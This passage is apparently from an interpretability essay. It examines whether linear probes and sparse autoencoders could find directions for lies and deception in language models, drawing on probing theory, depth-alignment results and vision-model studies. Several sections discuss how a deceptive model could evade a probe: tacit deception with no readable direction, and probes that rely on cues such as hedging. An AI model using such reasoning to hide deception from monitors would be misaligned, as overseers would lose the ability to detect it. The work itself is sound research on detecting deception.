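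An adjustable threshold counts as one more dimension, so *d* is 3 for the four cases of belief and assertion, which lie in a plane. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings, and the missing two are "lie" and "not a lie". Adding the third axis raises *d* to 4 and the count to all 16. No arrangement of the four points within the plane allows more than 14, so making "lie" readable without an extra dimension would make some other combination unreadable.

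With no more points than dimensions, a probe can separate every labelling. With *N* = 2*d* points in *d* dimensions, it can separate exactly half of them. In high dimensions, almost every labelling is separable when *N* is somewhat below 2*d*, and almost none when it is somewhat above. The residual stream of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so someone who labelled 5,000 of its activations by tossing a coin could expect to find a direction that fits every label.

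Such a direction would be useless on new examples, so a direction should be judged by how well it generalises. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if boundaries that fit the training labels can disagree about its class. For *N* randomly labelled examples in *d* dimensions that happen to be separable, his formula implies that the ambiguous share of new points is about *d*/(*N* − *d*) once *N* is well above 2*d*. That share is about half when there are three times as many examples as dimensions, and about a tenth when there are eleven times as many.

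Real properties should do much better than this. Cover did not account for the fact that examples in the same category tend to cluster, or for training methods that place the boundary midway between the groups. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) remark in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* that his count has been hard to extend to structured data, so there is no equally simple rule for activations. But the count shows why a probe's accuracy on its own training data is worth very little.

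### Does training build only useful directions?

An experiment by Sam Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, makes the premise about training look doubtful. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that language models often have a direction for the XOR of two features even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was absurd and set out to refute it.

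The test used about 3,000 statements on where cities are, half of them negated ("The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar"). Marks put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others, then recorded LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. Linear probes on these activations could tell whether exactly one of "Alice is speaking" and "the statement is negated" was true, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. The model has no obvious need for this XOR, but probes were as accurate on the XOR of every other pair of features Marks tried.

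The training set had fewer statements than the model has dimensions, so a perfect fit to the training data would not have been evidence. The held-out results are better evidence, but some other probes scored well below 50%, which should not happen with properly independent data. Marks traced this to how a small dataset had been divided, and a second experiment with 10,000 inputs served as a check. Marks also compared the model with a copy whose weights had been shuffled, and the results were evidence against the idea that any large network would have such directions by chance. One commenter had less success with a different model, reaching over 90% accuracy on each of two features but at most 75% on their XOR.

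Marks ended the post still unsure why the model computes XORs that seem useless. One explanation is that the model computes many combinations early on, before it is clear which of them will matter. A commenter suggested a simpler one, that the model computes each feature slightly differently depending on which others are present. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the shape direction had a constant part, (3, 0), and a part that flipped sign with colour, (0, 1). The flipping part is the XOR of shape and colour. A probe could not read it there because colour moved the activations along the same axis, but a space of thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for the two to lie along different directions. On this account, the useless XORs need no separate explanation, because they are a by-product of a feature's direction being imperfectly aligned across contexts.

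The by-product can still mislead a probe. Suppose we train a truth probe only on statements about geography, and the model also has a direction for the XOR of "true" and "about geography". The probe gives weight to both directions because the training data can't distinguish them. When the topic changes, the XOR part reverses. If its size is *s* times that of the truth part, the gap between true and false statements is multiplied by (1 − *s*²)/(1 + *s*²). With *s* = 1 the gap vanishes and the probe performs at chance, but with *s* = 1/3, 80% of the gap remains. Marks's data suggest that *s* is usually small. The speaker's name and the negation appeared among the three directions along which the activations varied most, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A small *s* would explain why probes often generalise even though the model seems to contain so many confusing directions.

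The premise is too strong, because a faint, readable direction can exist without lowering the loss. Training plausibly controls how strong a direction is and whether later layers use it, but Marks tested neither for the XORs.

Lee and colleagues also review experiments that tested whether a single linear step could turn the activation for a subject into the activation for a related object. This worked for country and capital but not for company and chief executive, although the model had learned both relations well. Later work found that success depended on how often the two items appear together in the training text. Chief executives are no more abstract than capitals, so abstractness again doesn't explain the difference.

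By the same reasoning, a model has a fair chance of learning a direction for lies. Novels, court records and arguments on the internet are full of lies, and the text that follows a statement often depends on whether the statement was a lie. A model that tracks this should predict the text better.

### One direction or several?

Any weighted sum of directions is itself a direction, so a model could represent deception both as a single direction and as a composition of simpler ones. For example, if the direction for "deception" were twice the direction for "says something false" plus the direction for "knows better", a single probe along the combined vector would detect deception, and adding that vector would steer the model toward it.

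There is also no fixed answer to which directions are the parts. An SAE might represent the combined vector as one latent or as two, depending on its size and how it was trained, even if the network stays the same. Lewis Smith gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A large enough SAE could learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, instead of six, one for each colour and each shape. Calling a direction "atomic" therefore means that some dictionary has a single entry for it.

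The alternative to a direction is a nonlinear combination, in which the parts determine the property but no weighted sum of them can detect it. XOR is the simplest example, and graded features provide others. Suppose two features range from 0 to 1 and the property is "both are above 0.5". The pairs (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.9) have it, while (1.0, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.0) do not. No straight line can separate the two groups, because the midpoint of the last two pairs, (0.65, 0.65), lies between the first two. Even "and" is easy for a weighted sum only when its parts are close to fully on or off.

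Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates two ideas that people run together when they say that a network spreads a concept over many neurons. In composition, the network describes a thing by combining independent features, such as "green" and "square". The other idea is superposition, the crowding of features described earlier. Olah borrows examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe about neurons that are either on or off. With four colours and four shapes, a network could use three kinds of code:

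- A local code has 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape.
- A compositional code has eight, one for each colour and one for each shape.
- A dense code has only four, and gives each coloured shape its own pattern of on and off, just as four binary digits can represent 16 numbers.

A weighted sum can select different sets from each of these codes. It can select any set from the local code, including "black circles and white triangles, but not black triangles or white circles", which is an XOR. It can select green things or squares from the compositional code, but not that XOR set. It cannot even select most of the colours from the dense code. A probe for "red" also works perfectly on the local code, by adding up the four red neurons, though Olah argues that such a network has no feature for red. Successful probing for a property therefore doesn't show that the network has a feature for it.

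A network with a local code for lies would have four neurons, one for each combination of belief and assertion, and "lie" would be the sum of two of them. The network would therefore have a direction for lying without explicitly comparing belief with assertion. But the number of neurons multiplies with every property added, and what the network learns about one combination does not carry over to the rest. A compositional code avoids both problems, so one would expect networks to favour it, but it needs an extra step to represent a lie.

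Composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. Olah estimates that *m* binary neurons can hold about *m* features that combine freely, or a number of items exponential in *m* if the items never combine and the network can retrieve them nonlinearly. Real features fall between these extremes because only a few are active at a time and many exclude each other.

Composition is also harder when relations are involved. To represent a conversation between two people, the network must bind "believes it" and "denies it" to the right person, since the belief may be Alice's and the denial Bob's. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that some proposed binding mechanisms use identity tags, vectors that mark which items belong together and have no meaning of their own. Someone looking for meaningful directions could find "belief" and "denial" but miss the tags, and so be unable to tell whether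 one person is lying or two people honestly disagree.

### The strong feature hypothesis

So far the argument has assumed that a network which handles a concept must represent it somewhere, as a direction or as a nonlinear combination. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) questions this. Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis but questions the strong version, which says that all or nearly all features are represented as directions. Smith also questions the assumption that each direction has one meaning a person could understand. If both were true, a complete list of directions would be a complete description of the network, and one could check the network for danger by going through the list.

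Smith argues that the world does not divide neatly into simple concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or less simple than "dog". Smith also argues that a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it. For example, a variable that counts the repetitions of some internal procedure might have its own direction, but nobody could identify it from the inputs that activate it.

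The philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation matters most for deception and intent. A chess player may picture the board explicitly but have no explicit representation of how knights move, only habits that produce legal moves. Smith's other examples are the chess program AlphaZero, which may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, and bacteria, which behave as if they had the goal of leaving descendants but don't represent that goal. A network could likewise be deceptive through many small tendencies that together mislead people, without any activation that represents deceiving them.

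One reader asked whether any experiment could distinguish a network that breaks the hypothesis from one whose directions people can't understand. Smith answered that a mechanism would count as breaking the hypothesis if it had a clear function but was hard to describe in terms of separate directions, and pointed to the circles that models use to represent days of the week. Another reader suggested that the nonlinear blocks in every transformer are already a counterexample. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, though believers in the hypothesis expected to explain those blocks as operations on directions too.

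A third reply is that we should expect single directions where a network has to make a decision, but not where it only has to combine things. A decision has a boundary between its two outcomes, and the direction at right angles to that boundary is the one that matters. Things that only have to be combined can occupy a space of several dimensions with no special direction in it. This seems right as a rule of thumb, and it suggests that whether to say something false is a better candidate for a direction than a general character trait that never comes up for decision.

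Smith later thought the essay had been too cautious and that its title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also concludes that it is almost certainly false that every feature is a clean linear direction, but that directions approximate many features well over a useful range.

How well tacit representation hides a deceptive model from a probe depends on what the probe is meant to detect. AlphaZero's search runs as a separate procedure around its network, and a single pass of a language model has much less room for such a search. Whatever process produces a false statement, the model's activations must at some point determine the words, and a probe may be able to read that choice. The probe might still miss the reason for the choice, because a model could have a readable direction for being about to say something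 it has marked as false and none for the purpose the falsehood serves.

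## How training and depth align a concept across contexts

How closely a concept's directions align across contexts depends on the data, the network's depth and its initial weights. Yang and colleagues worked out this dependence exactly for a simple kind of network. In their model, alignment has a ceiling that is not set by how abstract the concept is.

### Signal, interaction and final alignment

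Take the red and blue circles and squares again. Let *s* be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any vector that depends only on shape and colour is a sum of four parts:

$$v(s,c) = v_0 + s\,v_S + c\,v_C + sc\,v_{SC}$$

The constant part of the shape direction, *v<sub>S</sub>*, is the signal, and the part that changes sign with colour, *v<sub>SC</sub>*, is the interaction. The ratio of the interaction's squared length to the signal's is ν, so the alignment is again (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

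The network's inputs have such a ratio, ν<sub>x</sub>. Its targets, the outputs it is trained to produce, also have one, ν<sub>y</sub>. If the target for each picture is the list (*s*, *c*), then ν<sub>y</sub> is 0, because changing the shape always changes the target in the same way. If the target is (*s*, *c*, 0.283*sc*), the last entry depends on how shape and colour combine, and ν<sub>y</sub> is 0.283², or 0.08. Suppose ν<sub>x</sub> is 0.5, so the raw inputs have an alignment of only 0.33.

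The network is linear because each layer only takes weighted sums, but how it learns is still complicated because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. Deep linear networks have been used to study concepts before. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) found that they reproduce, at least qualitatively, a range of results about how people acquire concepts.

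During training, the signal and the interaction grow separately. Let λ be the strength (squared length) of one of them in the activations, and let *x* and *y* be its strengths in the inputs and the targets. With one hidden layer,

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,x\,y\,\lambda}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2}$$

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty on large weights in the output layer. While λ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *xy*. Once it is large, the denominator takes over and λ grows only as the square root of *xyt*. After long training, the ratio of interaction to signal therefore approaches √(ν<sub>x</sub>ν<sub>y</sub>), and the final alignment is

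$$\alpha_{\text{final}} = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

In the example, √(0.5 × 0.08) is 0.2, so the final alignment is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. If either ratio is zero, the alignment is perfect (a cosine of 1), so training on clean labels for shape and colour would produce perfect alignment no matter how tangled the inputs were.

### What depth adds

For a network with *L* hidden layers, the final alignment of the last one satisfies

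$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x + \frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y$$

where α<sub>x</sub> and α<sub>y</sub> are the alignments of the inputs and the targets. The inverse hyperbolic tangent looks forbidding, but arctanh α is just half the natural logarithm of 1/ν. The law means that ν changes by the same factor at every step from the inputs to the targets. A network with six hidden layers takes seven steps from 0.5 to 0.08, so each step multiplies ν by about 0.77.

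| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Alignment | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The last of the six hidden layers reaches an alignment of 0.81, compared with 0.67 in the network with one hidden layer. With 40 layers, the last would reach 0.846, but no number of layers would take it past 0.85, the alignment of the targets. Extra depth doesn't raise alignment in every layer, since the first of the six has an alignment of only 0.44, below the 0.67 of the shallow network's single layer.

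In this model, depth raises alignment towards a ceiling set by the training targets. Depth can also lower alignment. If we swap the two ratios so that the inputs are cleaner than the targets, the final alignment is still 0.67 with one hidden layer but falls to 0.44 with six.

These formulas have no term for how general or intangible a concept is. A concept has a low ceiling if the outputs the model is trained to produce in response to it vary across contexts. That could well be true of deception, since the text that follows a lie in a courtroom is unlike the text that follows a bluff at poker. Yang and colleagues note that ν<sub>y</sub> can be considerable in next-token prediction, where the target is a word sampled from many possible ones. They do not estimate it for any concept in a language model, so the law does not yet give a ceiling for deception.

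By the earlier formula, greater depth lowers the error of a probe moved from red to blue objects. Suppose the gap between blue circles and blue squares is four times the spread of the blue scores. At the one-layer alignment of 0.67, the probe misclassifies 9.1% of blue objects. The error falls to 5.2% with six layers and 4.4% at the ceiling, compared with 2.3% for perfect alignment. The formula closely matched the measured error throughout training in a simulated ReLU network with two hidden layers.

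The depth law holds only under several conditions:

- The four combinations of shape and colour are equally common, and the four parts of the vectors are at right angles to each other.
- Every layer amplifies a given part by the same factor. In the model, a network that starts out this way stays this way.
- Training runs long enough for the starting weights to stop mattering.
- The output layer is always the best one for the current activations, as if it learned much faster than the rest of the network.

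Yang and colleagues checked the last condition by simulating ordinary training alongside the simplified version. The two differed early in training, but their alignment and loss later became close.

### Starting weights and the early peak

If ν<sub>x</sub>ν<sub>y</sub> is below 1, alignment rises above its final value during the exponential phase because the signal grows faster than the interaction. Alignment then falls as the signal's growth slows and the interaction partly catches up.

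The smaller the starting weights, the longer the exponential phase lasts and the higher the peak. Growth starts to slow when γλ is around 1. In the one-layer example, if the activations start with the same ratio as the inputs, the equations give a peak of about 0.99 when the signal starts at γλ = 0.01, 0.79 when it starts at 1, and 0.68 when it starts at 10. The last of these is barely above the final value of 0.67.

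The time spent near perfect alignment grows with the logarithm of one over the starting strength, so with small enough starting weights it can outlast any training run of fixed length. Two models trained on the same data could therefore differ in alignment only because they were initialised differently, and a cosine near 1 would not be proof that the targets were clean.

This part of the theory also depends most on the assumption about the output layer. In the comparison with ordinary training, only the simplified version showed the early peak. However, alignment did rise and then fall in a small convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on images in the ordinary way, and it levelled off well below 1.

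### Why nonlinearities weaken alignment

A rectified unit that receives *s* + *c*, the sum of shape and colour, outputs 2 for a red square and 0 for everything else. Before rectification, changing a circle to a square raises the sum by 2 for both colours. After rectification, the same change raises the output by 2 for red objects and not at all for blue ones, so the nonlinear step has created an interaction between shape and colour.

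Yang and colleagues prove that this happens in general in very wide layers, both for ReLU units (including "leaky" ones, which shrink negative values instead of removing them) and for erf, a smooth S-shaped function. The nonlinear step multiplies the alignment by a factor between 0 and 1. If shape and colour are equally strong and nothing else varies, their formula for a ReLU layer reduces the alignment from a cosine of 1 to 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47.

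That result compares the two sides of a nonlinear step at one moment, but nonlinearities also change what a network learns during training. With one hidden layer of erf units, the final alignment before the nonlinear step stays close to the linear formula, while ReLU networks differ from it sharply. Even when the targets are perfectly clean, a ReLU network reaches a cosine of 1 only if ν<sub>x</sub> is at most 1. Above that, the final alignment falls, and it approaches −1 as the interaction increasingly dominates the inputs. A probe trained on red objects would then classify most blue squares as circles. Leaky units that halve negative values keep the alignment perfect up to a ν<sub>x</sub> of 9.

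In ReLU networks, input geometry matters more and target geometry less than the linear theory implies, which weakens the conclusion that targets alone set the ceiling. Large language models generally use smoothed variants of ReLU, so the ReLU results probably describe them better than the linear theory does. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the influence of input geometry is one reason such units do well at next-token prediction, where nobody can handcraft clean targets but the inputs have plenty of structure.

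### Tests in trained networks and in monkeys

The most direct test used small ResNets, image networks in which each block adds its output to its input. Yang and colleagues trained them on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, with random floor and wall colours, object sizes and orientations. In the runs that varied depth, they set ν<sub>y</sub> to 0.25, which would cap alignment at 0.6 in the linear theory. Final alignment in the last layer rose as the number of blocks increased from two to eight, and in the eight-block network it rose from layer to layer. In separate runs, larger starting weights lowered peak alignment. Each result averages 20 runs. The paper describes the agreement with theory as qualitative, so these experiments support the direction of the effects more than the exact formulas.

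The evidence from larger models mostly concerns nonlinearities. In DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabeled images, the alignment of shape rises through the 24 layers on the same pictures of cubes and spheres. This fits the depth law, but nobody varied the model's depth or its targets, and other theories also predict that later layers will be more abstract. Yang and colleagues then replaced the nonlinear function in one block at a time with the identity, which passes its input through unchanged, and measured the activations just after that block. Alignment improved or stayed the same at every layer.

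They did the same to the final block of Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, using 18 bilingual concepts. Each concept was a change from one language to another, such as English to Spanish, represented by 80 word pairs such as "water" and "agua". For each pair they subtracted one word's activation from the other's, then averaged the cosines between all these differences. Removing the nonlinearity raised the average from 0.207 to 0.242, with an increase for every concept. Probes trained on 40 pairs and tested on the other 40 were at least as accurate as before for every concept except French to Spanish, where accuracy fell from 85.0% to 83.8%. Mean accuracy across the 18 concepts rose from 94.4% to 95.3%.

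The improvement is small, and some of it might come from the fact that replacing a nonlinear function also changes how much the block contributes to the residual stream. The baseline is more relevant to the question of a ceiling, because a linear probe was right 94% of the time on new words even though the mean cosine was only about 0.2. The difference between "water" and "agua" includes much that is specific to those two words, which lowers the cosine between individual pairs but largely averages out over 40 pairs. A low cosine between single examples is therefore weak evidence that a concept lacks a common direction.

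Yang and colleagues tested alignment in brains using published recordings from two macaques. The recordings covered V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage. They chose boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs (a table's legs count). The direction for "limbed" is the step from boat to table among man-made things and from fruit to animal among natural ones. To make the two areas comparable, they used 88 recording sites in each. Alignment was 0.68 higher in IT than in V4 for both concepts, and the confidence intervals excluded zero.

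In IT, probes trained in one context and tested in the other were right 60% of the time for "limbed" and 66% for "natural". In V4 they were right only 37% and 39% of the time, worse than guessing, as one would expect from directions that partly oppose each other. The difference between the areas is large, but it comes from only four categories with eight objects each. It also can't distinguish the depth law from other reasons a later visual area might be more abstract.

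### Other accounts of where directions come from

Earlier theories mostly predicted that alignment would become perfect. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) treats the next word as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the next word must be royal but can be either "king" or "queen", so its gender is undetermined. The paper gives two reasons why gender should have one direction under this assumption.

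One reason a concept's directions align across contexts is the way a language model calculates probabilities. The logarithm of the odds of "king" against "queen" is the dot product of the context's vector with the difference between the two words' vectors. Suppose these odds equal the odds of "man" against "woman" in every context that leaves gender open. Then the two differences have the same dot product with all those context vectors, so they are identical except for any part perpendicular to those vectors. The odds are equal if the concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strict condition for real language.

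The second reason, which doesn't require such a match, comes from gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. When a context settles gender, the model has to push the probability of the wrong word towards zero, which it can do only by making a dot product larger and larger. Many directions would work, but gradient descent tends towards the one that separates the two cases by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every pair of words, so the cosines between the pairs approach 1. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were all above 0.97.

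In Meta's LLaMA-2, word pairs for the same concept were clearly more aligned than pairs for different concepts, but less aligned than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest two causes, the complexity of language and the possibility that "abstract concepts do not necessarily lie in a one-dimensional space", but they do not test the second. Under the theory of Yang and colleagues, the cause could instead be interaction in the inputs and targets, which would lower the cosines of concrete and abstract concepts alike. The cosine is 1 in the special case where the inputs, the targets or both are free of interaction.

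Jiang and colleagues also show that a model trained on too few kinds of context can end up with one direction for a concept when a second concept is present and a different direction when it is absent. Training on more kinds of context separates the two concepts. Their proofs assume that all the relevant concepts can be determined from the next word. That is reasonable for "king", but much less so for deceptive intent, which rarely shows in a single word.

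Other work attributes this alignment to the number of tasks a network performs. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) trained networks on many automatically generated tasks that shared hidden layers. This seemed to encourage disentangled representations, in which separate factors such as shape and colour vary separately in the activations. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves a stronger result, that any optimal classifier for several tasks has abstract representations if there are more tasks than input dimensions. The guarantee extends to transformers. Language modelling resembles a very large set of tasks, which may be why so many concepts have usable directions. However, a trained model is not an optimal classifier, and the theorem gives no estimate of how far short it will fall.

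### What the linear theory leaves out

Yang and colleagues' theory covers two concepts, each with two values. A real concept appears in thousands of contexts, and its directions may align closely in most of them but poorly in a few. A real network also has to fit many features into the same activations, and the theory has no term for the interference this causes. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Wang, Johnston and Fusi that, for any number of concepts, alignment in the last layer is perfect at the best possible solution. But that proof describes the end point of an ideal network, and what happens in real networks during training is still an open question.

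The more serious omission is relations such as lying, which no weighted sum of belief and assertion can detect. In this theory's terms, the step from honesty to lying among assertions is exactly opposite to the same step among denials, so inputs that represent only the belief and the assertion contain interaction but no signal. In the growth equation, a part with zero strength in the inputs never grows, however many layers the network has. The nonlinear steps that weaken existing directions are therefore also needed to create a direction for lying.

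The result changes if lies carry a slight cue, such as hedging. If the cue is 0.3 times as strong as the belief, ν<sub>x</sub> is about 11. With ν<sub>y</sub> still at 0.08, the depth law gives an alignment of 0.03 with one hidden layer and 0.72 with six. The deep network would have a fairly consistent direction separating lies from honest statements, and a probe along it would transfer well from assertions to denials. But that direction would come entirely from the hedging, so the probe would miss a liar who didn't hedge.

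## Vision models from edges to concepts

If deeper layers represent concepts more consistently, they should respond to things that look less and less alike. Vision models are useful for checking this because anyone can look at the pictures that activate a neuron and judge what they have in common. In convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, the counterpart of a neuron is a unit, a filter that scans the whole picture and maps how strongly each place matches it.

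### Colours first, objects later

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched units with concepts automatically. The researchers gathered pictures in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, including 11 colours, 47 textures, 584 objects and 468 scenes. For each unit, they took the 0.5% of locations where it was most active, then scored its match with each concept by dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area they covered.

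Suppose a unit's strongest responses cover 100 pixels, dogs cover 300, and 80 pixels belong to both. The score is 80/(100 + 300 − 80) = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, because 16 shared pixels would be enough in this example, even though 84% of the unit's strongest responses would then fall outside any dog.

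They also asked people to judge the units of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, after training it to recognise scenes.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units that people could interpret | 57 of 96 (59%) | 126 of 256 (49%) | 247 of 384 (64%) | 258 of 384 (67%) | 194 of 256 (76%) |
| Share of those units whose automatic label fitted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

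Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while the fifth had more detectors for objects and their parts. Some of the rise in the bottom row comes from the labels, which had too few colours and textures to describe many early units. During training, object detectors began to appear in the fifth layer after about 10,000 steps, without first being texture detectors. What a unit can detect seems to depend on how much computation comes before it, as one would expect from the argument about lies and earlier layers.

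Bau and colleagues then rotated the fifth layer's activations at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although such a rotation can leave the network's behaviour unchanged. So the original units matched concepts much better than random directions did. Other directions that don't line up with any single unit could still match concepts even better, and researchers later found many of them using SAEs.

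### A person in photographs, drawings and writing

Network Dissection could only find concepts that someone had labelled, and its most abstract labels were for objects and scenes. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined the images and words that most activated the units of CLIP, an OpenAI model. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions.

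In the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, one unit responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, and images of the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's units with human neurons that respond to one person in both pictures and writing. A face unit in an older network responded to photographs of faces but hardly to drawings or text. The Spider-Man unit is highly invariant, but its category level is low. Other units respond to broader themes, such as a religion, a holiday or mental illness.

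Striking examples are easy to pick out of thousands of units, so the researchers also checked a sample of 50. They could interpret 76% of them (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

The researchers collected about 650 images spanning the full range of activity of a unit that responds to Donald Trump. A person sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. Over 90% of the images that drove the unit more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The researchers also compared photographs of different public figures speaking at a microphone, which kept the setting roughly constant. Close associates such as Mike Pence also activated the unit, but less strongly.

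These controls show what a strong response means, but not how often the unit misses its subject. Most images produce activity near zero, so a few missed pictures of Trump would be hard to notice among them. Weaker responses can also mean something different from strong ones. One unit responds most strongly to African flags and country names, but its much more common medium responses mostly track the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Lowering the threshold on such a unit would change the concept it detects.

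CLIP also relies on written words when it classifies images. Because it treats a name and a picture as the same thing, a false label can easily mislead it. When Goh and colleagues wrote "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP's top answer changed from chihuahua to pizza, with a probability of 83.7%.

Broad categories don't always correspond to a single unit. CLIP has units for regions of very different sizes, from the Northern Hemisphere to the West Coast of the United States. But its general United States unit usually doesn't activate for the names of American cities, and narrower units such as the West Coast one activate instead. A detector for "anything American" would therefore have to sum the activations of several units.

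### Jealousy as a weighted sum

Dozens of CLIP's units respond to emotions. One for happiness responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and one for surprise responds to "OMG!" and to faces that are mostly hidden. English has far more words for emotions than this layer has emotion units, so Goh and colleagues worked out how CLIP recognises the others. Leaving aside a scaling factor and some spatial detail, CLIP scores an image against a caption as

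$$\text{score} = x^{\top} W t$$

where *x* lists the activity of the image units, *t* is the text network's vector for the caption, and *W* is a fixed table of weights. For any one caption, *Wt* is a list with one weight for each unit. The researchers calculated these lists for prompts such as "I am feeling jealous". They then fitted a classifier that favours short lists, to find the few units that best set each emotion apart from the rest, and cleaned up the results by hand. Some of the sums were:

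- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

As a check, they raised the activity of the most important unit for each word while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for that word went up.

So CLIP has no unit for jealousy in this layer, but the weighted sum gives it a direction. This is weaker evidence about mental states than it looks, because CLIP compares images with captions by a dot product. An image's score for any caption is therefore close to a weighted sum of the image units, whatever the caption means, and the classifier limited that sum to a few units. The result shows which cues CLIP uses for jealousy, but it couldn't have shown that jealousy needs a nonlinear combination.

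The sum of "success" and "grumpy" seems to leave out a relational property that jealousy depends on, which is whose success it is. One photograph might show a runner-up sulking next to a happy winner, and another a champion sulking over a trophy. If "success" and "grumpy" are equally active in both, both get the same score, although only the runner-up is likely to be jealous. A picture with twice as much success and no grumpiness would also get that score.

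Goh and colleagues similarly note that the emotion units respond to cues and don't necessarily correspond to what anyone in the picture feels. Some of the cues are plainly bad. The sum for "pressured" includes a unit for Asian culture, and the sum for "confident" includes a unit for being overweight. A direction for "deceptive" built the same way would find pictures that look like the ones people caption as deceptive, so it would have the same weakness as the lie probe that relied on hedging.

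### How high a single latent reaches

SAEs can be used to look for categories in vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and keep one activation for each. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels or captions. DINOv2 also has a class token, an extra activation that summarises the picture. The researchers trained a separate SAE on this token at each of the model's 40 layers and ran the SAEs on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 classes come from WordNet. For each latent, they found the narrowest WordNet category that contained every class the latent responded to, then calculated how much of that category the latent covered.

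At layer 24, most latents responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One of the few exceptions was active on seven kinds of bird, about 12% of the birds in ImageNet. By layer 36, 90 of the SAE's 12,288 latents each covered every class in a larger group, such as woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. (One sentence in the paper's discussion says that early layers match the hierarchy better, but its own measurements show the opposite.)

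Bau and colleagues also examined networks trained without human labels and found many texture detectors but few object detectors. They concluded that such training was much worse at producing interpretable concepts. DINOv2 was also trained without labels, yet it has latents for whole families of objects, so that conclusion needs revising.

However, the groups are not very high in the hierarchy. The whale latent, for example, covers orcas and grey whales, which are far below "animal". The measure may hide some broader latents, because one stray class can move the narrowest category far up the tree and sharply reduce the coverage. A latent that responded to every mammal and to one kind of teapot would score as a very poor detector of physical objects.

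Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, looked for a hierarchy with a Matryoshka SAE. Its first few latents are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and so is each larger set that includes them. This should push the first latents towards broad concepts. They trained one on photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, with five levels whose sizes matched the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. For each latent, they took the 16 pictures that activated it most and measured how far down the tree of life the pictures' common ancestors were.

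| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents up to and including this level | 3 | 16 | 69 | 359 | 1,536 |
| Average depth (1 = kingdom, 5 = family) | 3.33 | 2.92 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 4.06 |

The later levels are somewhat more specific, but the trend is weak and the first two levels are out of order. Even the three latents with the best chance of representing kingdoms had an average depth between class (such as birds) and order (such as owls). Using only the top 16 pictures could account for some of this, because a latent for all animals would look like an owl latent if owls happened to activate it most.

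The same paper's main measure, a monosemanticity score, favours narrow concepts by design. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate a latent. In a test with 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score 79% of the time about which of two latents had the more similar images. The highest scores go to latents for things like close-up pictures of koalas, while a perfect latent for "animal" would score badly because koalas and eels don't look much alike. Wider SAEs had higher top scores, which is good evidence that they find purer concepts, but not that they find more abstract ones.

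### Concepts that use several latents

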